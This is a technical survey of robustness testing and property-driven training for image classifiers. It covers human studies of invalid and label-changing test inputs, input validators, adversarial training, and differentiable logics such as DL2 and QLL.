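*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people. Its method, HyNeA, uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. HyNeA first generates an image of a chosen class, so the tester doesn't need a starting image from a data set. It checks that the classifier under test recognizes the image, then adjusts a small add-on to the diffusion model by following the gradient until the classifier gives a wrong answer. A penalty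 on pixel changes keeps the new image close to the first one.

Weissl and colleagues generated 700 tests with HyNeA and two other test generators, GIFTbench and Mimicry, for tasks that included recognizing objects, facial attributes and road users. On the object-recognition task, every test from HyNeA and GIFTbench, which are both diffusion-based, changed the classifier's prediction, as did 82 to 95% of Mimicry's tests. However, human raters judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original object, compared with 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry.

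HyNeA also queried the classifier far less often, needing about 25 queries per test for one classifier, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. It was only modestly faster, at 94 seconds per test compared with 109, because each adjustment requires tracing the gradient back through the whole diffusion process.

Simple alterations are still useful alongside newer generators. De Silva and colleagues tested two image-retrieval models with 50 ways of altering or generating images. Among the techniques whose images still looked realistic, simulated weather and a diffusion-based method called SaSPA produced the highest failure rates. The older kind of generator that Dunn and colleagues used produced some of the least realistic images. De Silva and colleagues tried each technique at only one strength, and they caution that the ranking could change at others.

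## How often do robustness tests give the wrong verdict?

Testers assume that an altered input still has the seed's label. When researchers asked people to check this on failed tests, people confirmed every failure in some experiments and fewer than one in twenty in others.

### Three kinds of error

The altered input may be meaningless, with no right answer. The alteration may also change the input's true label. Or the network may give the same wrong answer before and after the alteration, in which case the test passes. The table shows how these cases produce wrong verdicts when a tester compares a digit classifier's answer on the altered image with its answer on the seed, which is always an image of a 5.

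| Answer on the seed | What the altered image shows | Answer on the altered image | Verdict | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no digit | 3 | fails | false alarm: the input is meaningless |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | fails | false alarm: the answer is right |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | passes | missed fault |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | fails | real fault, found by luck |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | passes | missed fault |

A changed label can therefore mislead the tester in both directions. Meaningless inputs do harm even when the test passes, because they use up testing time that could have gone to realistic ones and so give a false sense of confidence (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, 2025).

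The extreme case of a stable error is a network that always gives the same output, which satisfies both standard and Lipschitz robustness. Suppose a digit classifier labels every image a 3 with 100% confidence. If we take 1,000 seed images, 100 of each digit, and alter each one 100 times, all 100,000 tests pass, although the classifier is wrong in 90,000 of them. A stronger attack would not find a violation, because the output never changes.

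Testers can catch this network by comparing its answers with the seeds' labels, because it misclassifies 900 seeds before anyone alters them. If they first discard the misclassified seeds, they keep only the 100 images of a 3, all of which pass. They therefore need to report accuracy on the seeds alongside robustness, but they can't measure that accuracy if the seeds are unlabelled.

Comparing several networks does not reliably prevent wrong verdicts. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) observed that this method missed errors that the networks shared and reported some correct answers as faults.

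### What people saw in the failed tests

For *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to judge failed tests from five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of an existing image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (Dunn and colleagues' method) change values inside a model that generates images. DeepJanus converts a digit into pen strokes, shifts the points that define them, and redraws the digit.

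The tests covered three tasks: handwritten digits from MNIST, photographs of house numbers from SVHN, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each tool produced 100 images for each digit task and, except for DeepJanus, 20 for ImageNet. DeepJanus was not used for ImageNet because Riccio and Tonella found no good way to describe complex photographs with a model of this kind. The classifier had assigned every image a different class from its seed's.

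They defined a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's domain, even if it doesn't look realistic. For an animal classifier, this includes a crudely edited picture of a dog but excludes a perfect photograph of a car.

The assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had to recognise one obvious image to show that they were paying attention. Two people judged each test image. For the digit tasks, they chose one of the ten digits or said that the image showed none. For ImageNet, they chose the seed's class, the class the network had predicted, another real object, or no real object. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity. They then counted how many of the valid images people still assigned to the seed's class, a measure they call label preservation.

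In the table, "valid" is the share of images that people recognised, and "kept label" is the share of those valid images that still showed the seed's class.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: kept label | House numbers: valid | House numbers: kept label | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: kept label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
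| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. People recognised nine in ten of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. The assessors clearly saw a 1 in one image that had started as a 5. Riccio and Tonella think this happens because Sinvad lets the values inside its image generator go outside the range they took during training, whereas Feature Perturbations does not.

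DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some digits almost entirely white or black. DeepJanus draws white strokes on black, which suits MNIST but not colour photographs.

Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate of the share of reported failures that people confirmed. The estimate is 99% for DLFuzz on MNIST and about 8% for Sinvad on house numbers. Some of the remaining 92% may also be real failures, because the network may have misclassified the new digit when a test changed the image from one digit to another. The published percentages don't show how often that happened.

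The study used only 5s as digit seeds and only pizzas as ImageNet seeds, and other classes may be harder or easier to turn into something else. The ImageNet samples are also very small. The assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's twenty images, so "60% valid" means six images, and "83% kept label" means five of those six. On house numbers, the assessors disagreed about 24 to 32% of each tool's images. Those were presumably the hardest to read, so true validity is probably lower than the table's figures.

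DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is also odd, since the tool makes only slight changes. House-number photographs are small and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have had trouble reading some of the seeds even before DLFuzz altered them. Human labels for the unaltered seeds would settle this, but the surveys covered only the generated images. The study also does not measure missed faults, because every image came from a failed test.

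### What false alarms do to a failure count

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues ran a similar study with 364 assessors (*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, 2024). They compared three kinds of image generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and rebuilds images; a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones; and a diffusion model. All three used the same search method and started from 100 seeds, excluding those the classifier got wrong. The table gives the results for house numbers with the larger of two step sizes.

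| Generator | Reported failures | Both assessors saw a digit | Still the seed's digit | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| Diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |

The diffusion model is the best generator by raw count, since the classifier failed on all 95 usable seeds. After human review, only four of those failures remain, and the GAN has found almost four times as many. People recognised 23% of the 95 images (22), and 18% of those (4) kept their label. Four is a lower bound on the real failures, because the 73 images excluded as unrecognised include some on which the assessors merely disagreed, and the 18 that changed digit may include real errors.

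A false-alarm rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. On ImageNet's pizza images, the same diffusion model with the same step size produced 73 failures, and people confirmed 63 of them.

False alarms also distort comparisons between networks. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests on a network and gets 500 failures, then retrains it and gets 400, an apparent improvement of 20%. Suppose also that in 300 of the tests, altering the image changed its correct class, and both versions of the network correctly returned the new class. Those 300 failures are false alarms that even a perfect network would trigger. The real failures fell from 200 to 100, so retraining halved them.

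The problem tends to grow as networks improve, because there are fewer real faults to find. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that failing images were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good.

Newer generators still produce some invalid images, and even HyNeA's did not always show the original object. Ghobari and colleagues worked with a power-line inspection company that had used a diffusion model to add snow, rain and fog to its photographs. Only 54.2% of the 6,493 altered images in their final data set were valid. On language tasks, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 62% of 967 manually checked failures were real.

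Some recent comparisons involve no human judges. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) measured the naturalness of tests from four generators with LPIPS, a score that uses a separate network to estimate how different two images look. They warn that simple distance measures often miss what people perceive. A small difference can also change the correct label, as when a short stroke turns a 5 into a 6.

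### Can a program recognise the bad tests?

Checking images by hand is slow, so several teams have built programs called input validators to do it. Riccio and Tonella examined two, SelfOracle and DAIV. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar kinds badly, so a large reconstruction error, the difference between an image and its reconstruction, suggests that the image doesn't belong to the task.

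The two validators set their thresholds differently. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to the errors on the training images and places the threshold so that only a chosen share of ordinary images would exceed it. Riccio and Tonella set this share to 0.01%. DAIV also accounts for how uncertain the reconstruction is. It needs a second set of images that clearly do not belong, such as pictures of clothing for a classifier of handwritten digits, and uses the threshold that best separates the two sets.

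On average, the validators' verdicts matched people's for 78% of the images, and SelfOracle did about 7 percentage points better than DAIV. Accepting every image would have matched people's verdicts 88% of the time, averaged over tools and tasks in the same way, because most of the images were valid.

The validators accepted some invalid images and rejected some valid ones. The valid images they rejected differed from the training data in ways that people ignore. For example, MNIST digits have a purely black background, which DeepXplore's alterations often lighten. People recognised 75 of DeepXplore's MNIST images as digits, but SelfOracle rejected 60 of these and DAIV rejected 65. Both validators rejected all 46 valid house numbers from DeepJanus, which are black-and-white drawings that look nothing like the training photographs.

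They also accepted images that people could not recognise, including all 18 of DeepXplore's invalid MNIST images. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including four of Sinvad's that showed no real object. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost any mixture of textures, even if it doesn't form an object.

Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its label. A 5 that has turned into a clear 1 resembles thousands of training images, so its reconstruction error is small. SelfOracle accepted all 67 of Sinvad's valid house numbers, although only about six of them still showed a 5.

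*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), which introduced the generator Mimicry, reports how often the network under test no longer ranked the seed's class among its two most likely answers, a possible sign that the label had changed. This happened in 23% of Sinvad's tests on house numbers and 59% on ImageNet, compared with 1% and 7% for Mimicry. The measure takes almost no computation, but it cannot distinguish an image that has changed class from one that the network gets badly wrong.

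### Tighten, filter or review

A tester can reduce false alarms by allowing only smaller changes. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed, because some tools limit only the size of each change, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

A strict distance limit makes tests miss some faults, so Vekariya and colleagues did not set one. Maryam and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show how many failures can be lost. With the larger step size, the GAN produced 96 failures, of which people confirmed 42. With a step one tenth as large, it produced 8, of which people confirmed 5. The smaller step raised the confirmed share from 44% to 63%, but it produced 37 fewer confirmed failures.

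Smaller steps can produce more real failures. On house numbers, reducing the step size raised the diffusion model's confirmed failures from 4 to 15. The search stops at the first image that the network misclassifies, so a large step may go straight to a different digit and skip the subtler failures in between. Across all their tasks, Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps made the images less valid.

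Another way to tighten the alteration is to hold an image generator closer to its typical output. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, did this by moving each image's internal code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1 the code stays as it is, and smaller values pull it closer to the average. Two assessors judged whether each of 25 failed tests per setting was a valid example of the seed's class, a single question that covers both validity and label preservation. On MNIST, they accepted 11 of the 25 at ψ = 1, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. The search also needed slightly fewer seeds at ψ = 0.6 than at ψ = 1, so lowering ψ did not make failures harder to find in this case.

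It made the accepted images more alike. Their average LPIPS difference fell from 0.194 to 0.152, so the tests covered a narrower range of digits and could miss faults that only unusual ones reveal. With 25 images per setting, the difference between 17 and 20 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 11 and 20 is less likely to be.

Filtering removes invalid tests after they are generated, without changing the generator. The number of faults it misses depends on how many valid tests it discards. As a filter, SelfOracle would have discarded 80% of the valid MNIST images from DeepXplore, all of which had made the network fail.

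Ghobari and colleagues get better results by combining a program with human review. Their tool, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and a small classifier uses these to classify the pair as valid or invalid. A person labels some of the pairs for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, the classifier trains on the new labels, and the process repeats until every pair has a verdict.

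On the power-line images, when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs (about 1,270), 96% of the final verdicts were right and about 260 were wrong. When they labelled 43% (about 2,790), 99% were right and about 65 were wrong. Removing each additional error therefore took about eight more labels. A public set of small photographs was harder, and people had to label 48.8% of the pairs to reach 96% and 82.1% to reach 99%.

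These figures are somewhat optimistic because they include the pairs that people labelled, which count as right by definition, and because they come from the best of 720 settings for each data set. In a separate comparison with older validators, HiL-TV kept 99.5% of the valid images on average, so this kind of filtering need not discard many real faults.

Labelling can require expertise. Ordinary labellers could see when artificial snow looked absurd, but only the company's specialists could tell whether an insulator that was cracked in the original image was still visibly cracked in the altered one.

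Reviewing a random sample takes the least work when the tester needs a reliable count of real failures rather than a set of tests free of false alarms. Suppose a tool reports 5,000 failures, and reviewers confirm 60 of 100 drawn at random. About 3,000 of the 5,000 are then real failures, give or take 500 at the 95% confidence level. Reviewing 400 instead of 100 halves that margin. Sampling discards no tests, so it loses no real faults, but it leaves false alarms among the unreviewed failures, and these can mislead anyone who retrains the network on them.

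Estimating the number of missed faults requires checking a random sample of the tests that passed. Suppose 95,000 tests passed, and reviewers find wrong answers in 2 of the 200 they check. The best estimate is 950 missed faults, but the true number could plausibly be between about 100 and 3,400. Reviewers would have to label far more tests to narrow that range than to check the failures, because wrong answers are much rarer among the tests that passed.

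## How is a property turned into a training loss?

The most direct way to make a network conform to a property is to train it on the tests it has failed. The engineer gives each failed test the label of its seed, adds it to the training set and resumes ordinary training. This needs no new loss function. If a network has only 33% confidence that a grainy 7 is a 7, cross-entropy gives that image a loss of 1.11, compared with 0.08 for the clean original at 92% confidence, so training can reduce the loss much more on the failed test.

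RobOT, a testing framework from 2021, is built around this loop. It estimates how much each test would improve the network's robustness if added to the training set, then generates more tests like the ones that would help most.

Retraining can teach the network wrong labels. If an alteration has turned a 5 into a 6, the false alarm enters the training set as a 6 labelled 5. The tests also go out of date, because the search found them by following the old network's gradients. The retrained network may classify every stored image correctly while a new search finds other violations in the same ε-balls. The engineer can then search and retrain again. Adversarial training repeats the search at every training step.

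### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss at each training example with the highest loss anywhere in its ε-ball:

min_θ E[ max_{x ∈ B(x₀; ε)} L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over the training examples (x₀, y). The formula contains two opposed searches. The inner one looks for the input that makes the loss as large as possible, and the outer one looks for parameters that keep even this loss small. Training alternates between them:

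1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Keep the parameters fixed and run PGD around each example to find an altered input with a high loss.
3. Keep the altered inputs fixed and move the parameters one step down the gradient of the loss at those inputs.
4. Discard the altered inputs and go on to the next batch.

With a 40-step attack, each update of the parameters requires 40 gradient computations for the search and one more for the update itself.

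Step 3 ignores that the worst input may move when the parameters change. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if x is the worst input in the ball, a small step that reduces the loss at x also reduces the worst-case loss. The justification is only approximate in practice, because PGD may miss the worst input and ReLU networks are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply exactly.

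The objective applies only to properties that give every input in an ε-ball the same known label. Many useful properties have a different form. Property 2 of ACAS Xu only forbids ranking "clear of conflict" last, so there is no single correct label to put into the cross-entropy. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers to give every picture of a car a higher score for "truck" than for "dog". This property compares two wrong answers, which cross-entropy treats alike.

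### Adding the property to the loss

Property-driven training keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered examples and adds a second term for the property. For a property of the form "for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", the objective is

min_θ E[ L(θ, x₀, y) + λ · max_{x : P(x)} ⟦Q⟧(θ, x) ]

⟦Q⟧ is a numerical translation of Q that grows as the violation gets worse, and λ sets the property's weight in the loss. Training works as before, except that the search is now for the worst violation of Q in the region that P describes. Flinkow and colleagues instead weight the two terms by λ and 1 − λ, which changes only the overall scale.

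P and Q need different treatment. Flinkow and colleagues turn P into a region directly. A bound on one input variable gives a box, "and" gives the intersection of two regions, "or" gives their union, and "not" gives the complement. The bounds must be constants. Some properties of the gliding drone they studied limit one input by an amount that depends on another, for example by limiting the drone's height relative to a sloping flight path. Such a region is not a box, and their method can only approximate it.

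One could also translate P into a penalty and let the search weigh it against everything else. Fischer and colleagues explain why this works badly. Suppose Q requires the score of the correct class, s_y(x), to exceed δ. The search for a counterexample would then have to minimize

max(0, ‖x − x₀‖ − ε) + max(0, s_y(x) − δ)

The first term is positive while x lies outside the ball, and the second is positive while the property still holds. The terms can differ greatly in size, in which case a gradient method greedily reduces one and makes little progress on the other. PGD avoids this problem by projecting x back onto the ball after each step. Fischer and colleagues therefore remove from the formula any input condition whose region is fast to project onto, such as a box or a ball, and translate only the rest.

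Strong classification robustness, which sets a threshold η for the confidence in the correct class, shows how close the new objective can be to adversarial training. With the DL2 translation and η = 0.52, the loss at an input x is

max(ln 0.52 − ln f_y(x), 0)

Since −ln f_y(x) is the cross-entropy, this term equals the cross-entropy minus 0.654, or zero if that difference is negative. The grainy 7 with 33% confidence gets a loss of 1.109 − 0.654 = 0.455. Adversarial training would push the confidence towards 100%, whereas this term is zero from 52% upwards, where only the ordinary loss still raises the confidence.

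The loss can also work without labels. Fischer and colleagues trained a network to predict the shortest distance from one node of a graph to every other node, without giving it any correct distances. They trained it on 300 random graphs with 15 nodes each, using only logical facts, such as that the starting node has distance zero, that no distance is negative, and that the distance can rise by at most one along any edge. Its mean squared error on new graphs was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct distances and 0.668 for always predicting a distance of one.

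### Setting the weight

If λ is too small, the property has little effect on training, and if it is too large, the network may satisfy the property by giving a constant output. A fixed λ is also hard to choose because the two losses have different scales and their gradients change during training.

*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, which compares several translations, therefore recalculates the weight from the gradients:

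λ = α · ‖∇_θ L‖ / ‖∇_θ ⟦Q⟧‖

The two norms measure how strongly each loss affects the parameter update, and α sets the size of the weighted logical gradient relative to the prediction gradient. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* uses α = 0.5 throughout. With this value, if the gradient of the prediction loss has norm 2.0 and that of the logical loss has norm 0.1, λ is 10. The weighted logical gradient then has norm 1.0, half that of the prediction gradient.

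This rule makes comparisons between translations fairer. Multiplying ⟦Q⟧ by ten divides λ by ten and leaves the update unchanged, so the scale of a translation's output doesn't affect training, but the direction of its gradient still does. The rule needs a special case for batches where the logical gradient is exactly zero, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

Flinkow and colleagues use GradNorm, an algorithm designed for networks that learn several tasks at once. It adjusts the weight on each task's loss during training to keep the gradients comparable in size, and gives more weight to a task whose loss is falling more slowly than the others'.

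### Translating logic into arithmetic

A differentiable logic is a set of rules for computing ⟦Q⟧. It assigns a number to each comparison in the formula and an arithmetic operation to each "and" and "or". The logics differ even in which numbers mean "true". In the table, a and b are quantities such as class scores, and A and B are the values of two parts of a formula.

| Logic | True | a is at most b | A and B | A or B |
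|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 | max(a − b, 0) | A + B | A · B |
| Gödel (fuzzy) | 1 | 1 − max((a − b)/(a + b), 0) | min(A, B) | max(A, B) |
| Product (fuzzy) | 1 | same | A · B | A + B − A · B |
| Łukasiewicz (fuzzy) | 1 | same | max(A + B − 1, 0) | min(A + B, 1) |
| STL | above 0 | b − a | an average weighted towards the smaller | an average weighted towards the larger |
| QLL | 0 or less | a − b | (1/p) ln(e^(pA) + e^(pB)) | −(1/p) ln(e^(−pA) + e^(−pB)) |

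**DL2.** DL2 translates each formula into a number that is zero or positive, where zero means that the formula holds. It translates "and" as a sum, which is zero only if both terms are zero, and "or" as a product, which is zero if either factor is zero. Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss for the complete formula is zero exactly when the formula holds.

DL2 has no operation for "not", so it rewrites the formula until "not" applies only to single comparisons, and then reverses those comparisons. "Not (a is at most b)" becomes "b is less than a", and "not (A and B)" becomes "not A or not B". A strict comparison such as "b is less than a" gets the loss for "b is at most a", plus a fixed penalty if the two numbers are equal.

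Property 2 of ACAS Xu shows how the product behaves. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be lower than at least one of the other four scores. Suppose that score is 3.0 and the others are 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.9. The four comparisons fail by 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and their product is 0.1. The slope of a product with respect to one factor is the product of the other factors, which is 1.0 for the comparison that fails by 0.1 but only 0.05 for the one that fails by 2.0. Training therefore concentrates on the comparison that is easiest to satisfy, which makes sense because only one has to hold. The drawback is that when all the failures are small, the slopes almost vanish before the property holds. If each comparison fails by 0.1, for example, the loss is 0.0001 and every slope is 0.001.

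Logicians developed **fuzzy logics** long before machine learning, to reason about statements that are true to a degree between 0 and 1. For training, the loss is 1 minus the degree of truth. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) put the main differentiable logics into one common language and checked many of their properties with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The comparison in the table, for positive a and b, comes from their paper, *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*.

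The fuzzy versions of "and" agree when every part is either fully true or fully false, but can give quite different gradients in between. Suppose two parts have truth values of 0.3 and 0.4. The Gödel "and" gives 0.3, and only the first part affects the result. The product gives 0.12, and raising either part increases it. The Łukasiewicz "and" gives 0, and a small change to either part has no effect. Fischer and colleagues criticize an earlier system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, for having zero gradients like this. When two numbers that should both be 1 start at 0.2, its formula has a gradient of zero, whereas DL2 gives a loss of 1.6 that falls as either number rises towards 1.

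**STL.** This translation takes its name from Signal Temporal Logic, a language for stating requirements on signals that change over time. Varnai and Dimarogonas designed it in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020). Positive numbers mean true and negative numbers mean false, so the value shows by how much a requirement holds or fails. Its "and" takes any number of parts at once. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be their values, let m_min be the smallest, and let rᵢ = (mᵢ − m_min)/m_min. The result is

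Σ m_min e^(rᵢ) e^(νrᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ) if m_min is negative

Σ mᵢ e^(−νrᵢ) / Σ e^(−νrᵢ) if m_min is positive

and zero if m_min is zero. Both formulas are weighted averages in which the smallest part has the largest weight, and a larger ν concentrates the weight on it further. The result always has the same sign as m_min, so it is positive exactly when every part is.

**Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL)** reverses the sign, so a lower number means "more true", just as a lower loss is better. A comparison becomes a difference, and "not" changes the sign. "And" is a smooth version of the maximum, since a conjunction is only as true as its least true part, and "or" is a smooth version of the minimum. Both approach the exact versions as the parameter p, called the hardness, grows. The logic's designers chose these formulas partly because machine learning already uses them. Cross-entropy, for example,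 contains a sum of exponentials inside a logarithm.

### One property in four kinds of logic

Suppose a classifier gives the true class a score of 2.0 and the other two classes scores of 2.5 and 1.0. Classification robustness requires the other two scores to be at most 2.0. The first exceeds this limit by 0.5, and the second is 1.0 below it.

DL2 computes max(0.5, 0) + max(−1.0, 0) = 0.5. In QLL, the two comparisons have the values 0.5 and −1.0. At hardness 1, the soft "and" gives ln(e^0.5 + e^−1.0), or about 0.70. At hardness 5, it gives about 0.50, almost exactly the maximum of the two values.

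Suppose training lowers the first rival's score to 1.9. The property then holds by a margin of 0.1. The table gives the loss before and after this change, with the sign of STL reversed so that lower is better in every row.

| Translation | First rival at 2.5 (property fails) | First rival at 1.9 (property holds) |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fuzzy, all three versions | 0.11 | 0 |
| STL, ν = 1 | 0.48 | −0.10 |
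| QLL, p = 1 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The DL2 loss is now zero and stays zero under small changes to the scores, so its gradient is zero too. The fuzzy losses behave the same way. QLL still has a nonzero gradient. At hardness 1, lowering the first rival's score by a small amount reduces the loss by 0.71 times that amount, and lowering the second rival's score reduces it by 0.29 times. At hardness 5, the figures are 0.99 and 0.01, so nearly all of the gradient is on the closer rival's score.

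If training stops once the property holds, the property may hold only narrowly, and only at the one input that the search has examined. The search also needs a slope to follow. Where the property holds by a clear margin, the DL2 loss is flat, so a search that starts there has no direction in which to increase the loss, even if a violation lies close by. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* suggests this as one reason why verifiers prove fewer properties of networks trained with DL2.

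The original DL2 algorithm partly avoids the problem. During the search, Fischer and colleagues minimize the loss of the property's negation instead of maximizing the loss of the property. In the example, the negation is "the first rival scores more than 2.0, or the second does". Its loss is 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1, and it falls as either rival's score rises, so the search has a gradient to follow towards a violation. Once the search reaches a violation, this loss is zero and provides no gradient towards a worse one. The training step still uses the loss of the property itself, which has no gradient if the search ends at an input where the property holds.

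QLL has a different weakness, in that a positive loss does not prove a violation. At hardness 1 its loss is 0.24 although the property holds. The soft "and" of n parts is never below their maximum and exceeds it by at most (ln n)/p. A conjunction of simple comparisons therefore holds at that input if its value is zero or less, but may hold or fail if the value is small and positive. The soft "or" errs in the other direction, so two false comparisons with a value of 0.1 each give −0.59 at hardness 1, which wrongly indicates success. To count violations, an engineer has to check the original comparisons.

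The full QLL formula for classification robustness also compares the true class with itself, which adds a term of e^0 = 1. At hardness 1, the loss in the example becomes ln(1 + e^0.5 + e^−1.0), or about 1.10. This is exactly the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the 33% confidence that softmax gives the true class. For this property, QLL at hardness 1 gives the same loss as adversarial training, and the whole objective is adversarial training plus the ordinary loss on unaltered examples. The translation produces a new loss only for other properties or other values of the hardness p. Because of the extra term, the loss for this property is positive at any finite hardness, however well the network does.

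### Shadow-lifting and the no-go theorem

The value of an "and" should increase when any of its parts improves. The exact minimum lacks this property. With truth values of 0.3 and 0.4, for example, improving the second part changes nothing until the first exceeds it. Varnai and Dimarogonas call an "and" that has this property shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues define it formally: the slope with respect to each part must be positive when the other parts all share some nonzero value.

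The same problem arises when the property itself contains a maximum. The condition "no pixel changes by more than b" limits the largest change, so its gradient involves only one pixel. When Fischer and colleagues used DL2 to search for inputs with specified features, they replaced this condition with one comparison for each pixel, joined by "and". The new condition is equivalent but can give a gradient for every pixel over the limit, and the searches became much faster. Two equivalent ways of writing a property can therefore train a network differently.

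Shadow-lifting is a property of the "and" alone, so a loss can still be flat even if its "and" is shadow-lifting. DL2 translates "and" as a sum, which is shadow-lifting because it has slope 1 in each part. The loss in the example is flat because DL2 cuts the comparisons off at zero before adding them.

Two further requirements come from ordinary logic. An "and" is idempotent if "A and A" has the same value as A, so writing a requirement twice does not double its weight. It is associative if "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)", so the placement of brackets does not matter. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation on two numbers can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting at once.

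A short argument shows why, if one takes shadow-lifting in the strong sense that the result always rises when either part rises. Write A∘B for "A and B". By associativity and idempotence,

A∘(A∘B) = (A∘A)∘B = A∘B

The left side combines A with A∘B, and the right side combines A with B. If the two sides are equal, A∘B must equal B, because a strictly increasing operation cannot give the same result for two different second parts. The same argument applied to the first part shows that A∘B must also equal A. Then A would equal B, which is false whenever the two parts differ.

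Every differentiable logic therefore has to lack at least one of the three:

| "And" in | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel logic | yes | yes | no |
| Product logic | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes |
| QLL | no, but the error is only (ln 2)/p | yes | yes |

Because of these gaps, listing a requirement twice in DL2 doubles its contribution to the loss, and moving brackets in STL changes the result. For example, with ν = 1 and two failed requirements, A = −1 and B = −0.5, "(A and A) and B" gives −0.85, while "A and (A and B)" gives −0.94. This is why the STL formula takes all the parts at once. In QLL, repeating a requirement adds a fixed amount, 0.69 at hardness 1 and 0.14 at hardness 5. Repeating a formula that makes up the whole loss therefore leaves its gradient unchanged, but repeating one part of a longer formula gives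 that part more weight.

The theorem does not show which gap does the least harm. A lack of idempotence seems minor, because an engineer can easily avoid listing a requirement twice. Missing gradients seem worse, because they affect training even when the property is well written. But the logics differ in several ways at once, including their range of values and their treatment of comparisons, and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* acknowledges that its experiments cannot fully separate these effects.

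### What the adequacy theorem proves

Training on a translated property assumes that a lower loss means a network closer to satisfying the property. DL2's theorem guarantees that a loss of zero means the property is satisfied, but it gives no logical meaning to the difference between losses of 0.5 and 0.3. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) call this kind of guarantee "of little use" because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. This criticism is too strong for a single input, where DL2's loss often does reach zero, as in the example above, but it is fairer for the average loss over a whole training set.

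Their own theorem gives a meaning to every value of the QLL loss. In ordinary logic, a formula either has a proof or does not. In QLL, each proof has a number, called its validity, which one computes by starting from the numbers attached to the axioms and combining them as the rules of the logic prescribe. The provability of a formula is the least upper bound on the validity of its proofs. The axioms include the network's outputs at the input x, where a score of s contributes the number e^(−s). For a property Q at a fixed input x, the theorem states that

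e^(−⟦Q⟧) = the provability of Q

In the running example at hardness 1, the loss of 0.70 corresponds to a provability of 0.50. When the first rival's score falls to 1.9, the loss drops to 0.24 and the provability rises to 0.79. With the exact maximum instead of the soft one, the same change raises the provability from 0.61 to 1.11. In this limit, a value of 1 or more means that the property holds in the ordinary sense. At finite hardness, the threshold of 1 is not exact, so the property can hold at 0.79.

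Capucci and colleagues present this as a formal reason to minimize the loss, since a lower loss means a higher degree of satisfaction. This is partly true by definition, because they define the degree of satisfaction as e^(−⟦Q⟧). The substantial result is that a separate proof system, with its own rules, gives the same number. The loss is therefore more than an arbitrary penalty, and an engineer can rewrite a property by the rules of the logic and know how the loss will change.

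The theorem's equation holds for any network, trained or untrained, including one that badly violates the property. It does not imply that gradient descent will reach a low loss, or that a network with a low average loss will pass a verifier. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* lists the lack of a proven bound between the loss and actual satisfaction of the property among its main limitations.

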